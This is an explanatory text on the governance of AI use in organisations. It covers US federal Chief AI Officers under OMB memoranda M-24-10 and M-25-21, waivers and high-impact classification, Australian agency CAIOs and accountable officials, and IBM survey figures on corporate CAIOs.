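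Weber has the power to suspend the system because he has the technical access and nobody judges him on how many vacancies he fills. He may still be reluctant to switch off a system he maintains, so he must do so whenever the risk manager or equality lead asks in writing, and raise any objections afterwards. Restarting takes two people because wrongly restarting the system is more dangerous than wrongly suspending it. Weber should also practise the switch-off once, in case it needs a password that only the vendor has.

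Suspending the tool would not be very disruptive, because it would add only about four hours of reading a week if recruiters already review the rejections properly. The company receives about 230 applications a week, and reading all of them at four minutes each would take a little over 15 hours. Proper review of the rejections already takes more than 11 of those hours.

National bodies that enforce equality law may eventually read this table. Under the July amendments, they will be able to obtain documents about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the employer. A company will be in a better position if it can produce a dated objection and a named person's answer rather than only the minutes of a meeting.

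### What 600 hours of review buys

Reviewing 9,000 rejections at four minutes each takes 600 hours a year, or more than a third of one full-time job. At an assumed €45 an hour, it costs €27,000.

The value of this review depends on how many mistakes the recruiters find. If 5% of the tool's 9,000 rejections are wrong, it has rejected 450 suitable people. Catching 60% of these mistakes would recover 270 of them at a cost of €100 each, while catching 10% would recover 45 at €600 each. If the recruiters also reverse 2% of the correct rejections, hiring managers will have 171 more unsuitable applications to read. The company won't know which figures are closest to its own until it tests its recruiters.

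At this pace, the tool also saves no reading time, which weakens the case for buying it. Without it, staff could read all 12,000 applications in 800 hours. With it, recruiters spend 600 hours on the rejections and hiring managers spend 200 on the other 3,000. The tool may still improve the choice of candidates or bring the strongest ones forward sooner. But a company that promised its board large savings will be tempted to cut the review to 30 seconds per rejection, which takes only 75 hours. It would then risk making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the recruiter's signature would give rejected applicants little protection.

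The company can reduce the work in more honest ways. Suppose 3,000 of the rejected applicants want driving jobs and lack the licence that the law requires. A recruiter can confirm this in 30 seconds, so those cases take 25 hours and the other 6,000 take 400. The total falls to 425 hours, and recruiters don't have to rush any decision that needs judgement. The company should still check a sample of the licence cases, in case the tool has misread foreign licences.

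Checking the reviewers takes more staff time. The forced-error test would take four recruiters 16 hours in total. A blind second review of 300 confirmed rejections, at eight minutes each, would take 40 hours. If the equality lead and Weber together spend four hours a month on the tool's results, that adds 48 hours a year. The vendor's quote will not include these 104 hours, so Nowak needs to budget for them before the company signs the contract.

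## The Chief AI Officer in US federal agencies

Marta Nowak is responsible for one hiring tool, but a large US federal department may use AI in hundreds of ways. Since 2024, every federal agency has had to name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), a senior official who encourages the agency's use of AI and manages its risks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, defined the job in March 2024 and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised definition, the CAIO has clearer powers to exempt an AI system from safeguards than to stop one.

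### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, carried out an executive order by President Biden. It listed 21 duties for the CAIO: ten on coordination, four on promoting innovation and seven on managing risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 but kept the CAIO, the governance boards and many of the safeguards.

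| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties listed for the CAIO | 21 | 10 |
| Minimum meetings of the governance board | Two a year | None stated |
| Who can decide that a presumed high-risk use is not one | Only the CAIO | An appropriate official, who notifies the CAIO |
| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Not required |
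| Letting people opt out of AI | Required where practicable | Not required |
| Signature of the person accepting the risk | Not required | Required |

The job has shrunk less than the shorter list suggests, because one of the ten duties has five parts. But OMB dropped the CAIO's explicit duties to run a risk management programme, to assess risks when necessary, and to set up controls that keep non-compliant AI out of use. The 2024 officer already had to advocate for AI inside the agency and to the public, but promotion is now more prominent, and OMB introduces the CAIO as someone who will "champion" the agency's AI goals.

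### Ten duties and a seat on the board

The ten duties fall roughly into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Duties |
|---|---|
| Promoting | Promote responsible AI adoption; advise on preparing staff for AI; advise on AI investments |
| Coordinating | Work with other officials to keep AI use lawful; advise the agency's leaders; represent the agency on outside bodies |
| Recording | Maintain the inventory of AI uses; see that the agency lists and shares its AI code and data; help track spending |
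| Controlling | Make sure the agency has processes to identify high-impact AI, monitor it, have it independently reviewed, comply with the rules and track it all centrally |

The groups overlap, because OMB expects the CAIO to promote adoption "through a governance and oversight process".

In the 24 departments and major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, the CAIO must belong to the senior ranks of the civil service. In smaller agencies, the minimum is grade 14 of the 15-grade General Schedule, one grade lower than in 2024. Every CAIO must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or equivalent, who is usually the agency's second-in-command.

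The agency can give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer (CIO), if that person has significant expertise in AI. OMB also allowed this in 2024, but at the 24 large agencies it required AI specifically, not data or IT in general, to be a primary part of the CAIO's role. M-25-21 doesn't include that requirement, so it is easier for a busy CIO to treat AI as a secondary duty.

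The large agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the CAIO is vice-chair. Its members include people responsible for IT, security, data, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights. They coordinate the agency's use of AI, but the memorandum doesn't require them to approve individual systems.

### A benefits system goes through the process

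Suppose a housing agency buys software that recommends which tenants should lose rent support because they no longer qualify. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used for certain purposes meets this test, including decisions about whether people remain eligible for benefits.

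If an official still concludes that this software does not meet the definition of high-impact, perhaps because a caseworker makes the final decision, the official must explain why in writing to the CAIO. The CAIO can reverse that conclusion at any time, but has to notice it first and be willing to overrule a colleague. The caseworker's involvement should not by itself rule out high-impact status, since OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

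If the software counts as high-impact, the agency has to test it before use. When a vendor withholds its code and data, the agency can submit test cases and examine the results. The agency then writes an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the existing process and covers the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment.

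Someone in the agency who did not help develop the software reviews this assessment. Suppose she notices that the test included few seasonal workers, whose income varies from month to month, and that the software often wrongly recommends stopping their support. The agency must include her comment in the assessment and show it to the person who accepts the risk, but nobody has to respond to it. In 2024, OMB required the CAIO, an oversight board or another suitable office to check that a system's benefits outweighed its risks, and to make this check part of the release process. The new reviewer is independent of the developers but has no guaranteed influence, and bank supervisors consider influence essential to effective challenge.

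Next, an official signs a risk acceptance. OMB wants agencies to let trained and accountable people do this "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose whoever is accountable for the results of the work, which here is the head of rent support. Signing makes it harder for her to claim later that somebody else made the decision. She also knows what happens to a family when its support stops. But she may have wanted the software to clear a backlog, and nobody outside her programme has to agree to the acceptance.

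Once the software is in use, the agency must monitor it and train the staff who act on its output. Tenants must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". However, the agency no longer has to tell a tenant that AI contributed to the decision, so she may know that her support has stopped without knowing to question how software interpreted her income.

### What the CAIO can waive

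The CAIO can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system if a written risk assessment shows that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO must consult other relevant officials, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still justified. The agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The CAIO cannot delegate this power to a subordinate.

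In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) describes this standard as more permissive than the one in the Biden memorandum. The test is worded the same in both, but there is a new exemption for pilots, which don't have to follow all the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies them. OMB sets no maximum for either limit, so a cautious CAIO should write an end date and a maximum number of people into the certificate.

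| Decision | Who makes it | The CAIO's part |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a presumed high-impact use as not high-impact | An appropriate official | Can reverse it |
| Review the impact assessment | An employee who did not help develop the system | Sets up the review process |
| Accept the risk | A trained, accountable official | Oversees compliance, with no stated veto |
| Waive a required practice | The CAIO | Grants or revokes the waiver |
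| Exempt a pilot | The CAIO | Certifies and tracks it |
| End a non-compliant use | The agency | Shares responsibility, with no stated power to switch it off |

A CAIO who thinks the rent software is too dangerous can insist that it is high-impact and refuse any waiver. If the agency then completes every required practice and the head of rent support signs, the memorandum gives the CAIO no explicit way to stop her, so the CAIO would have to persuade the deputy secretary.

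### How little "suitable" oversight specifies

OMB requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". It does not specify what the reviewer must see, how long each case should take or whether she can reject a recommendation without her manager's permission. The EU's AI Act is also fairly general, but it requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support.

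If the rent software recommends stopping support for 40,000 households a year, two full-time reviewers would have about five minutes for each household, and one would have about two and a half. An agency could call either arrangement suitable, and a programme head with a tight budget has a reason to choose one reviewer.

Some flexibility is sensible, because a system that shuts down a dangerous machine may have to act before anyone can approve the shutdown. But OMB could have required each agency to write down the reviewer's task and test whether people can do it. The 2024 memorandum went a little further by requiring agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight. It also named automation bias as a problem that training should address, which M-25-21 does not. A housing agency that wants its caseworkers to catch the errors about seasonal workers now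 has to work out the details itself.

### Compliance plans with no waivers in them

Agencies had until the end of September 2025 to publish plans for complying with the new memorandum. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found about 20 of these plans for its review, *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. For nine of the 24 large agencies, it found neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy that OMB also required. Two of the agencies missing one or both documents mentioned the government shutdown when asked.

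The plans differ mainly in how much checking they describe. At the Department of Transportation, a committee on safety, rights and security advises the CAIO, and a database tracks determinations and waivers. The Department of Energy has a working group and a checklist for identifying high-impact uses. The Securities and Exchange Commission said only that it planned to develop a waiver process.

Most agencies described in their plans how they would grant waivers, but none reported having granted one. Four said they had found no use that needed a waiver, and most of the rest did not say. The lack of reported waivers is weak evidence that CAIOs were strict, because agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place and few would have needed a waiver in September.

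### The deadline of 3 April 2026

After that deadline, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance information for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

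Other agencies relabeled some of their systems. The Department of Energy changed the listing of two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be right, since a general office assistant is not usually the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the timing gives the public a reason to ask for the written explanation.

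The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. Homeland Security agents use a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with a database. Without an update, outsiders cannot check whether the department followed the safeguards for this app, one of the government's most intrusive uses of AI, though the missing update does not prove that it skipped them.

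The reporters found that the Department of Energy's CAIO had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. This one example isn't enough to show whether CAIOs use their waiver power well.

### The fuzzy edge of "principal basis"

The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, or 12.3% of all the uses agencies reported. In 2024, agencies had reported 351 uses that affected rights or safety, or 16.5% of the total. The share fell partly because the total grew quickly.

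For a fairer comparison, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Agencies kept 175 of the earlier high-risk uses in the new category and downgraded 32, nine of which were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. They upgraded eight others. This suggests considerable continuity, although the matching would have missed any system that had been renamed.

In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. This phrase was already in the earlier memorandum, and officials disagree about what it means. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection called its uses high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis. Two offices at the Department of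 Justice gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, about one for every four they kept in the category. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be clearer, but it would also include a tool that only puts files in date order for a caseworker.

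A worse fault of the present test is that adding a reviewer makes it easier to argue that the AI is not the principal basis for a decision. Uber and SCHUFA each made a similar argument about people's involvement to try to avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions. A better test would compare decisions made with and without the AI's recommendation on a sample of cases. If caseworkers stop support for 70% of flagged households when they see the software's recommendation, but for only 20% of the same households when they don't, the software is having a large effect, regardless of what is written on the form.

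### Did AI use grow by 70% or double?

Published figures for growth in AI use appear to conflict because they cover different years and agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI use nearly doubled across 11 agencies between 2023 and 2024. The increase of almost 70% covers all reporting agencies over the following year.

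| Source | Period | Agencies | Reported uses | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 2023 to 2024 | 11 | 571 to 1,110 | 94% |
| Brookings | 2024 to 2025 | All that reported | About 2,130 to 3,600 | 69% |
| Brookings | 2023 to 2025 | All that reported | 710 to 3,600 | Fivefold |

Federal use of AI has almost certainly grown, but none of these figures measures that growth alone. The 69% figure is the increase in listed entries. NASA went from 18 reported uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, and told FedScoop that this was due to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development. Without NASA, the increase for 2025 is about 50%. Some agencies also list ordinary statistical software, or list one tool several times for different offices. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still pilots or not yet in operation.

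### What a complete record says about harm

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. This figure shows how much work remained rather than widespread disobedience, because agencies' inventories were due in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline for the safeguards. It also includes safeguards that agencies listed as in progress. The VA's 90 completed entries show that at least one large agency then did a good deal of the remaining work.

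A complete entry is only the agency's own statement that it has carried out a practice. It does not show whether the test included the people most likely to suffer from errors, or whether anyone acted on the reviewer's comments. An incomplete entry is not reliable evidence of harm either, because an agency may document a harmless tool poorly.

The number of high-impact uses is also a poor guide to the number of people at risk. The rent software would be one entry whether it affected 400 households or 40,000. If it wrongly stopped support for 2% of 40,000 households, 800 would lose money they needed for rent. An agency could complete every field in the inventory without publishing how many households wrongly lost support.

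To learn about harm, the housing agency would need to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those where the software recommended no change, and publish the error rate and the number of people affected. The records OMB already requires are still useful for finding contradictions, as with NASA's unfinished review, and identifying which official to ask.

### Who is left to do the work

A CAIO can make little use of the role's powers without staff who understand test results. The Biden administration began hiring AI specialists in late 2023, but many were still on probation when the Trump administration began cutting staff in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements in 2024 that mentioned AI skills. For full-time posts, it found only 160 between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left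 in 2025 and that the government cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. Neither Brookings nor Langevin could establish how many AI specialists remain.

Six of the 12 agencies that GAO consulted for its 2025 report were already having trouble attracting or developing people with generative AI expertise. There has also been turnover among CAIOs. According to FedScoop, in autumn 2025 the Office of Personnel Management had an acting CAIO after the previous one left, and the CIOs of the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Housing and Urban Development were also serving as CAIOs. The government's AI website no longer lists each agency's CAIO.

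A CAIO who also holds another job has less time for this work. If the VA's CAIO spent just five hours a year on each of the 90 high-impact uses in operation, the total would be 450 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. Staff can do most of the reading, but the CAIO still has to decide on waivers and pilots personally.

A CAIO depends on other officials in areas such as privacy. Each agency already has a senior privacy official with separate legal duties, and a CAIO who waives an AI safeguard cannot waive those duties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges experts had identified in protecting privacy when using AI. The guidance fully addressed two: improving the workforce's skills and scaling up systems with privacy protections. GAO recommended that OMB either update the guidance or help agencies share information, possibly through its council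 of CAIOs or the separate council of privacy officials. Using both councils would make sense, because CAIOs meeting alone may agree on a practice that the privacy officials later have to reject.

### Can one person promote AI and police it?

The best argument for combining these tasks is that people bring their plans to someone who can help them. The head of rent support will talk to the CAIO early if the CAIO can help her find money and staff. At that point, it is still easy to add seasonal workers to the test or choose a different vendor. An official who only enforced rules might first hear about the software from the inventory, which depends on offices reporting their own uses.

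The combined role also brings influence. The CAIO advises the head of the agency and serves on the board with the deputy secretary. When a known supporter of AI says that a system isn't ready, colleagues are less likely to dismiss the concern as habitual caution. Good safeguards can also help adoption in the long run, because a scandal over wrongly stopped benefits would make the next project harder to approve.

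The drawbacks of delay appear before its benefits. Suppose the CAIO is also the CIO whose department bought the rent software, and the independent review is unfinished two weeks before a deadline. The CAIO could switch the software off, grant a waiver, certify it as a pilot or leave unchallenged a colleague's opinion that it is not high-impact. Any of these might be justified, but the last three keep the software running, and an official whose success depends on adoption has a reason to prefer them. M-25-21 bars developers from reviewing the impact assessment, but it does not bar CAIOs from granting waivers for systems they bought themselves. EU law is stricter with data protection officers, who may not monitor data processing if they decide its purposes and methods.

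So far, there is more evidence of an opportunity for abuse than of abuse itself. Reporters have found only one waiver, and nobody has shown that CAIOs caused the reclassifications or that those decisions were wrong. No study has compared agencies that combine the tasks with agencies that separate them. M-25-21 already divides some of the work by having one person review the assessment and another accept the risk.

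The most practical answer is to keep the CAIO's job undivided but require the deputy secretary's approval where the CAIO has a conflict of interest. If the CAIO has bought, built or sponsored a system, the deputy secretary should have to approve any waiver or pilot exemption for it, and any decision that it is not high-impact. This would not break the rule against delegation, which only stops the CAIO from delegating waiver decisions to subordinates. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, already has a similar arrangement. According to Langevin, its staff submit waiver requests to both the CAIO and a board that includes the agency's senior leaders.

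A deputy secretary may want AI adopted as much as the CAIO does, and will have less time to study the case. The agency should therefore let its privacy or civil rights office choose the independent reviewer, and require a written answer to each serious objection before anyone signs. Someone would then have to explain, for example, why it was acceptable to launch the rent software without testing it properly on seasonal workers.

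## The Chief AI Officer in Australian agencies and in companies

Australia splits the work of a US federal CAIO between two officials. Since July 2026, each Commonwealth agency has needed a CAIO to encourage the use of AI, alongside an "accountable official" who handles the rules and risks. Companies have also been appointing CAIOs, but the job differs greatly from one company to another. Much of the evidence on how common and useful these CAIOs are comes from IBM, which sells AI technology and consulting.

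### Compliance by 104 of 106 agencies

Australia's finance minister, Katy Gallagher, announced in November 2025 that agencies would have to appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO), as part of an AI plan for the public service. She later told a Senate hearing that AI leadership across agencies had been "patchy". The Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS* says that agencies had to choose someone from their senior leadership team. The CAIO did not have to be a technical expert. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reports that the job brings no extra pay.

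Of the 106 agencies that had to appoint a CAIO, 104 did so by 1 July. One of the other two, the National Environmental Protection Agency, only came into existence that day. GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* now lists the other, the Inspector-General of Taxation, among the agencies with a CAIO. The rule covers departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Government bodies with their own legal identity were only encouraged to appoint a CAIO, and 18 of those 74 had named one.

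Most agencies were slow to appoint a Chief AI Officer. The Department of Finance's *Estimates Brief* (2026) counted 37 appointments among 104 agencies on 22 May. The total that also includes the separate legal bodies rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 on 29 June, so about half of the officers were named in those two weeks.

The deadline clearly led agencies to name CAIOs, but the appointments are weak evidence of a change in leadership, because an agency can quickly add the title to an executive's existing job. In early July, Information Age understood that the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the government's AI policy, had met the accountable officials but had not yet begun its expected meetings with CAIOs. Counting the CAIOs who had given up some of their old duties to make time for the new ones would be more useful than counting appointments.

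### Three roles and their duties

Agencies have had accountable officials since late 2024. In December 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) added a third role, the accountable use-case owner, who answers for a particular use of AI. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* sets out the duties of officials and owners. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, describes the CAIO.

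| | Chief AI Officer | Accountable official | Use-case owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Promote the use of AI and lead change | Put the government's AI policy into effect | Answer for one use of AI |
| Typical duties | Find worthwhile uses, share guidance, question old processes | Report high-risk uses, act as the agency's contact on AI | Assess the impact, monitor the use, repeat the assessment when needed |
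| Who can hold the role | One senior executive | One person, several people or the chair of a committee | One person, or several from different units |

Suppose a veterans' agency wants software to summarise medical reports for the staff who decide claims. The CAIO might spot the opportunity and persuade doubtful managers to try it. The head of claims, as use-case owner, would assess how the software could affect veterans and keep checking it once staff were using it. If the assessment showed a high risk before safeguards were taken into account, the accountable official would have to notify the Digital Transformation Agency.

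Notification does not stop the project. Under the standard, it is meant to help the government manage risks. A new committee of experts will review high-risk uses, but its advice is not binding. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *People*, the part of the AI plan that created the post, CAIOs will have the "mission and authority to effect change". The Department of Finance expects them to work within risk boundaries set by the accountable officials. Neither the information pack nor the standard names anyone who can switch off a system, so an agency needs to decide who can before a CAIO and an accountable official disagree about a system.

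### When one person holds several roles

The Department of Finance wants the CAIO and the accountable official to be different people "where possible", but it allows agencies, particularly smaller ones, to give both roles to one person. It recommends that agencies that do this state explicitly how that person will handle the tension between promoting AI and guarding against its risks.

The accountability standard does not bar an accountable official from owning a use case either. In a small agency, the same executive could promote a tool, own it and be the official it must be registered with. This is a poor arrangement for anything riskier than an office assistant, because nobody else is required to check for a missing assessment. A small agency could ask another agency's accountable official to review its few high-risk uses.

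Although IP Australia, the patent and trade mark office, has about 1,100 staff, it gave the top two roles, accountable official and CAIO, to its deputy director general. It had done so by June 2026, when ANAO, the national audit office, published an audit of its patent tools. The agency did not want "a dichotomy between driving adoption and engagement with AI" and answering for the risks. This argument has some merit, because an executive who will have to explain a failure may promote AI more carefully.

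The auditors found completed and endorsed risk assessments for 13 of the agency's 30 AI tools, drafts for another five, and no documented assessment for the remaining 12. In April 2026, the agency said it had paused its assessments of older tools until it finished reviewing its AI governance.

Blaming the dual role for these gaps would be unfair, because the deputy director general became CAIO only in February 2026 and the agency had introduced its first AI tool in 2018, long before the current rules. The auditors judged its use of AI in patent work "largely effective". None of its tools decides the outcome of an application, and the agency gave a low risk rating to all but one of the tools it had assessed. It had not assessed 12 others, which may not all be low risk.

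The lack of clear use-case owners seems a more serious weakness than having one person at the top. IP Australia's policy did not define owners' responsibilities or identify who held the role. The agency also treated Microsoft Copilot as a single use case, though it had given out 608 licences. One employee might use Copilot to summarise a public report and another to analyse sensitive information. The government's policy defines a use case by its task, which gives an owner something specific to assess.

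The agency also lacked good evidence about benefits. In 2019, its executive board asked for a plan to estimate and track the time that AI saved, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had started work on the plan. A CAIO needs this information as much as an accountable official needs risk assessments. Without it, decisions about AI can depend on weighing enthusiasm against worry, even when one person holds both roles.

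An agency can appoint different people as CAIO and accountable official and still have one report to the other. iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) reports that the foreign affairs department's accountable official was its CIO, and that its CAIO reported to him. A CAIO in that position may hesitate to challenge the accountable official's caution. The reverse would be more dangerous, because an accountable official who reported to the CAIO might hesitate to object to a harmful system. The National Archives has made its head of technology the CAIO and its chief information and data governance officer the accountable official, which is closer to what the Department of Finance intended.

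### IBM's rise from 26% to 76%

IBM (2026) reports that 76% of surveyed organisations said they had a CAIO, up from 26% in 2025. The company's research institute and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 "CEOs and equivalent senior leaders" in 33 geographies and 21 industries between February and April 2026.

With 2,000 respondents, the 76% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points. The larger uncertainties are which organisations took part and what they counted as a CAIO.

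IBM's press release did not specify which survey produced the 26%. The same figure appears in a study by IBM (2025) and the Dubai Future Foundation, which surveyed more than 600 CAIOs in 22 countries. A survey of CAIOs alone cannot show how many organisations have a CAIO, so the 26% must come from a wider group. Unless that group resembled the 2026 sample, part of the increase may come from comparing different kinds of organisation.

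If both figures are right and describe similar organisations, about two-thirds of those without a CAIO appointed one within a year. The share of Australian government agencies with a CAIO rose even faster, from about a third to nearly all in under six weeks, because the government was adding the title to existing jobs. Companies might have done the same, in which case we could learn little from the increase about how they manage AI.

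In IBM's description, "equivalent" refers to the survey respondents, not to the CAIO post. But a chief executive whose company has a "chief data and AI officer" could reasonably answer yes to a question about CAIOs. Information Age's July 2026 list of appointments at Australia's four largest banks shows how much this matters.

| Bank | Title | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Westpac | Chief data, digital and AI officer | May 2025 |
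| Commonwealth Bank | Chief AI officer | November 2025 |
| National Australia Bank | Chief AI officer | March 2026 |
| ANZ | Chief data and AI officer | April 2026 |

Two of the four banks have a CAIO if only the exact title counts, and all four do if combined titles count. If half of the CAIOs in IBM's survey also had combined titles, counting only the exact title would lower the survey's figure from 76% to 38%. Four banks in one country can't be used to estimate the true share, but they show that the definition can affect the figure far more than sampling error does.

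Both counts are useful. A combined title may be sensible, because AI depends heavily on data. Someone who wants to know how many companies have an executive working mainly on AI needs the strict count, though even that would include people who hold the title alongside another job.

### What a bank's CAIO can actually decide

Westpac's officer reports to the chief executive, which seems to be common. IBM's 2025 study found that 57% of CAIOs reported to the chief executive or the board, and 76% said other top executives consulted them. This 76% is unrelated to the later figure of 76% for organisations that have a CAIO.

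Douglas Ross, a consultant on AI and business change, told Information Age that the reporting line is the clearest sign of what a company wants. In his view, a CAIO under the finance chief will look for savings, one under sales will look for revenue, and only one under the chief executive can change the whole business. He often sees companies create the post without giving the CAIO the authority to change how people work. His advice is about getting more value from AI, so it doesn't address who should restrain the CAIO.

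A reporting line shows whom the CAIO can talk to, but not whether the CAIO can spend money or approve a system. Suppose a bank's head of retail wants an AI agent that can refund customers' fees. If the CAIO has a budget, they can pay for a trial. Otherwise, they have to persuade the head of retail or the CIO to pay, and may end up only advising, despite their senior title.

Authority over deployments changes the job more. If the bank requires the CAIO's approval before the agent goes live, the CAIO can insist on a limit of, say, $50 per refund. But if the bank also judges the CAIO by the number of agents deployed, this approval does not provide the effective challenge that bank supervisors look for. The chief risk officer should be able to block the launch or lower the limit, and the CIO should be able to cut off the agent's access to accounts in an emergency.

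The bank should write these powers into the CAIO's terms of appointment. If the CAIO and the chief risk officer both report to the chief executive, any unresolved dispute goes to the chief executive, who probably created the CAIO post to speed up AI adoption. Letting the chief risk officer take the dispute to the board's risk committee would help offset the chief executive's likely preference for speed.

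### Do companies with a CAIO earn more from AI?

IBM reported in a 2025 study that organisations with a CAIO had a 10% higher return on their AI spending. IBM attributed this to the CAIO, but a comparison like this cannot separate the effect of the post from other differences between organisations that have one and those that don't.

A simple example shows the problem. Imagine 100 companies that are good at using AI and earn a 20% return on it, and 100 that are bad at it and earn 10%. Having a CAIO makes no difference to any of them. If 60 of the good companies and 40 of the bad ones happen to appoint one, the average returns are

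with a CAIO: (60 × 20% + 40 × 10%)/100 = 16%

without a CAIO: (40 × 20% + 60 × 10%)/100 = 14%.

Companies with a CAIO earn about 14% more in this example, a bigger gap than IBM found, even though the post has no effect. Real companies could easily sort themselves this way. A company with better data or more money might be more likely to create the post, and one whose early projects succeeded might appoint a CAIO to expand them.

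The CAIOs who answered the survey have an obvious interest in reporting good results, and they may be the only people in their companies who try to calculate a return on AI. The figures for companies without a CAIO must have come from other people, who may have calculated the return differently. SiliconANGLE's *Chief AI role gains traction* (2025) reports that most organisations in the survey were still running pilots, so many of the returns may have been early estimates.

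Even if IBM's claim of a "10% higher" return is true, the gain may not cover the cost of a CAIO. A company that spends $20 million a year on AI and earns a 15% return makes $3 million. If "10% higher" means that the return rises by a tenth, to 16.5%, the company gains $300,000. A CAIO with a small staff could easily cost $1 million, so the company would have to spend about $67 million a year on AI to break even on the post. If IBM meant ten percentage points, the company would gain $2 million, which would more than cover that cost.

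*Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), a survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, found that one group of companies had expanded 10% more AI projects across the whole business than others had. These companies had appointed a CAIO "with real authority", but they had also changed who controlled which parts of the business and created other new roles, so the survey does not show whether the CAIO made the difference. Expanding a project also does not necessarily make it profitable, and only 10% of the chief executives said that AI agents were mainly driving growth.

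At most, these surveys show that companies with CAIOs tend to report somewhat better results. A more convincing study would follow companies for several years before and after they appointed a CAIO, and compare them with similar companies that appointed one later. It would use audited costs and revenue where possible.

Australia's rule offers a chance to do something similar in government, since most agencies appointed a CAIO because they had to, not because they were already good at AI. Researchers could compare changes in those 106 agencies with changes in the 56 separate legal bodies that had not named one by July. They would have to collect much of the data themselves, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which requires agencies to keep a register of AI uses, does not apply to the 56 bodies. The comparison would also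 need care because the two groups do different work.

### Alternatives to a separate CAIO

Other arrangements can give an organisation most of what a CAIO offers. The right choice depends on how many different uses of AI the organisation has and how badly an error could hurt someone.

| Arrangement | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CIO takes on AI | Small or medium-sized organisation that mostly buys office tools | May treat AI as only a technical matter |
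| Risk-side AI officer | Lender, insurer or benefits agency whose AI affects people directly | May discourage useful, low-risk projects |
| Committee | Organisation whose divisions share systems and rarely need quick decisions | Slow, and members can blame each other |
| Distributed owners | Organisation with many different uses and a reliable register | Uneven standards, and gaps between owners |
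| Separate CAIO and risk official | Large organisation with many uses, some of them high-risk | Expensive, with duties that overlap those of the CIO |

Expanding the CIO's job is the cheapest option, because the CIO already knows the systems and suppliers. The Department of Finance warns that a CIO may overlook the human and policy side of adopting AI. Social Cyber's editorial *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* (2025) questions whether an executive who adds AI to a technology job can give it enough attention. These concerns are reasonable for a department that makes decisions about millions of people, but they matter less for an 80-person architecture firm that uses AI to draft emails and take notes, where a separate CAIO would have little to do.

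The chief data officer is another candidate. A Government of Canada guide (2026) recommends that departments' chief data officers take a lead in both AI adoption and AI governance. This suits organisations whose main difficulty is poor or scattered data. But it also makes one office responsible again for both promoting and controlling AI, so a department with high-risk uses would still need someone outside that office to challenge its decisions.

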